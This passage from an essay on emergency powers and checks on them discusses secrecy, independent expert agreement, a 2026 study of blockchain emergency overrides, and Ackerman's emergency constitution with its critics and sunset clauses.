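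The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick would have said this doesn't prove her wrong, since an act may do good only as long as it stays secret and rare. *Secrecy in consequentialism* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2010) defends him, and *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston, 2013) argues that the usual arguments for requiring publicity fail. *Publicity in morality* (Hooker, 2010) replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer's attack on Hooker's view that moral rules must be suitable for public acceptance. Even if Sidgwick was right in theory, secrecy is dangerous for someone who may have misjudged the threat, because nobody else can correct her.

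An official who can't give her reasons beforehand can still give them afterwards, as Gross recommends. He prefers this to Locke's view that the public tacitly accepts it when rulers break the law for the common good.

**Independent agreement.** Suppose she has a 60% chance of being right and consults an outside expert who judges such questions correctly 80% of the time. Her chance rises to 86% if he agrees and falls to 27% if he disagrees, so in the first example she should act only if he agrees. But if he agrees only because he has read her report and trusts it, she has no new evidence that she is right.

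Consultation takes time, though sometimes not much. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) studied emergency interventions on blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency transactions. In 52 verified cases, small groups of keyholders typically contained a theft in about 30 minutes, and designated committees in 60 to 90 minutes. Decisions by vote took days or weeks. The committees succeeded more often than the keyholders, in 54% of cases compared with 38%.

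Elem and Talmon also model the choice between these arrangements. Each has a standing cost from concentrating power, even if nobody ever uses it, plus the expected cost of an attack. An attack costs its damage per minute times the minutes it lasts, plus the disruption caused by the intervention. If an attack has a 10% chance and would drain $100,000 a minute, responding in 30 minutes instead of 75 saves $450,000 on average. Giving the keyholders that power would be worthwhile only if concentrating power further cost less than $450,000. Stolen money is a distant analogy for human extinction, but the comparison suggests that a small panel appointed in advance could check many urgent decisions.

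If a legislature grants emergency powers in advance, the government doesn't have to choose between breaking the law and doing nothing in a crisis. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes letting the executive act alone for only a week, or two if the legislature isn't sitting. After that, renewing the powers would require increasingly large majorities in the legislature. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the committees that supervise the powers, and the government would have to show those committees all its documents.

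Tribe and Gudridge object that Ackerman leaves the powers themselves vague. They recall Justice Robert Jackson's warning in 1944 that a court ruling excusing an emergency measure lies about "like a loaded weapon" for any authority with a plausible claim of urgent need. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, thinks Ackerman's own diagnosis rules out his remedy. If politicians exploit panic, it is hard to see why they would adopt rules that stop them from doing so. They might adopt such rules in a calm period, when each party fears what the other would do with unlimited powers, but they would have to finish before the emergency.

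The Westminster Foundation for Democracy calls expiry dates simple and effective but warns that governments can keep extending them and that much depends on the quality of the review. Britain's Coronavirus Act came up for renewal every six months, but MPs could only accept or reject it as a whole. According to the New Law Journal's *MPs give verdict on Covid laws* (2022), a parliamentary committee criticised these "take it or leave it" votes.

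The rules also determine who benefits from a deadlock. Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to end an American emergency over the president's veto, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep it going. At the last stage of Ackerman's scheme, just over a fifth of the legislature can end an emergency. He designed the scheme for terrorist attacks, which he did not think would threaten the state's existence. After such an attack, the greater danger may well be that emergency powers last too long. With an existential risk, ending them too soon could be worse. In November 2025 thieves attacked Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange. Elem and Talmon report that its operators could pause some of the newer pools of money, but their power to pause certain older pools had expired, and the thieves succeeded in stealing from those.
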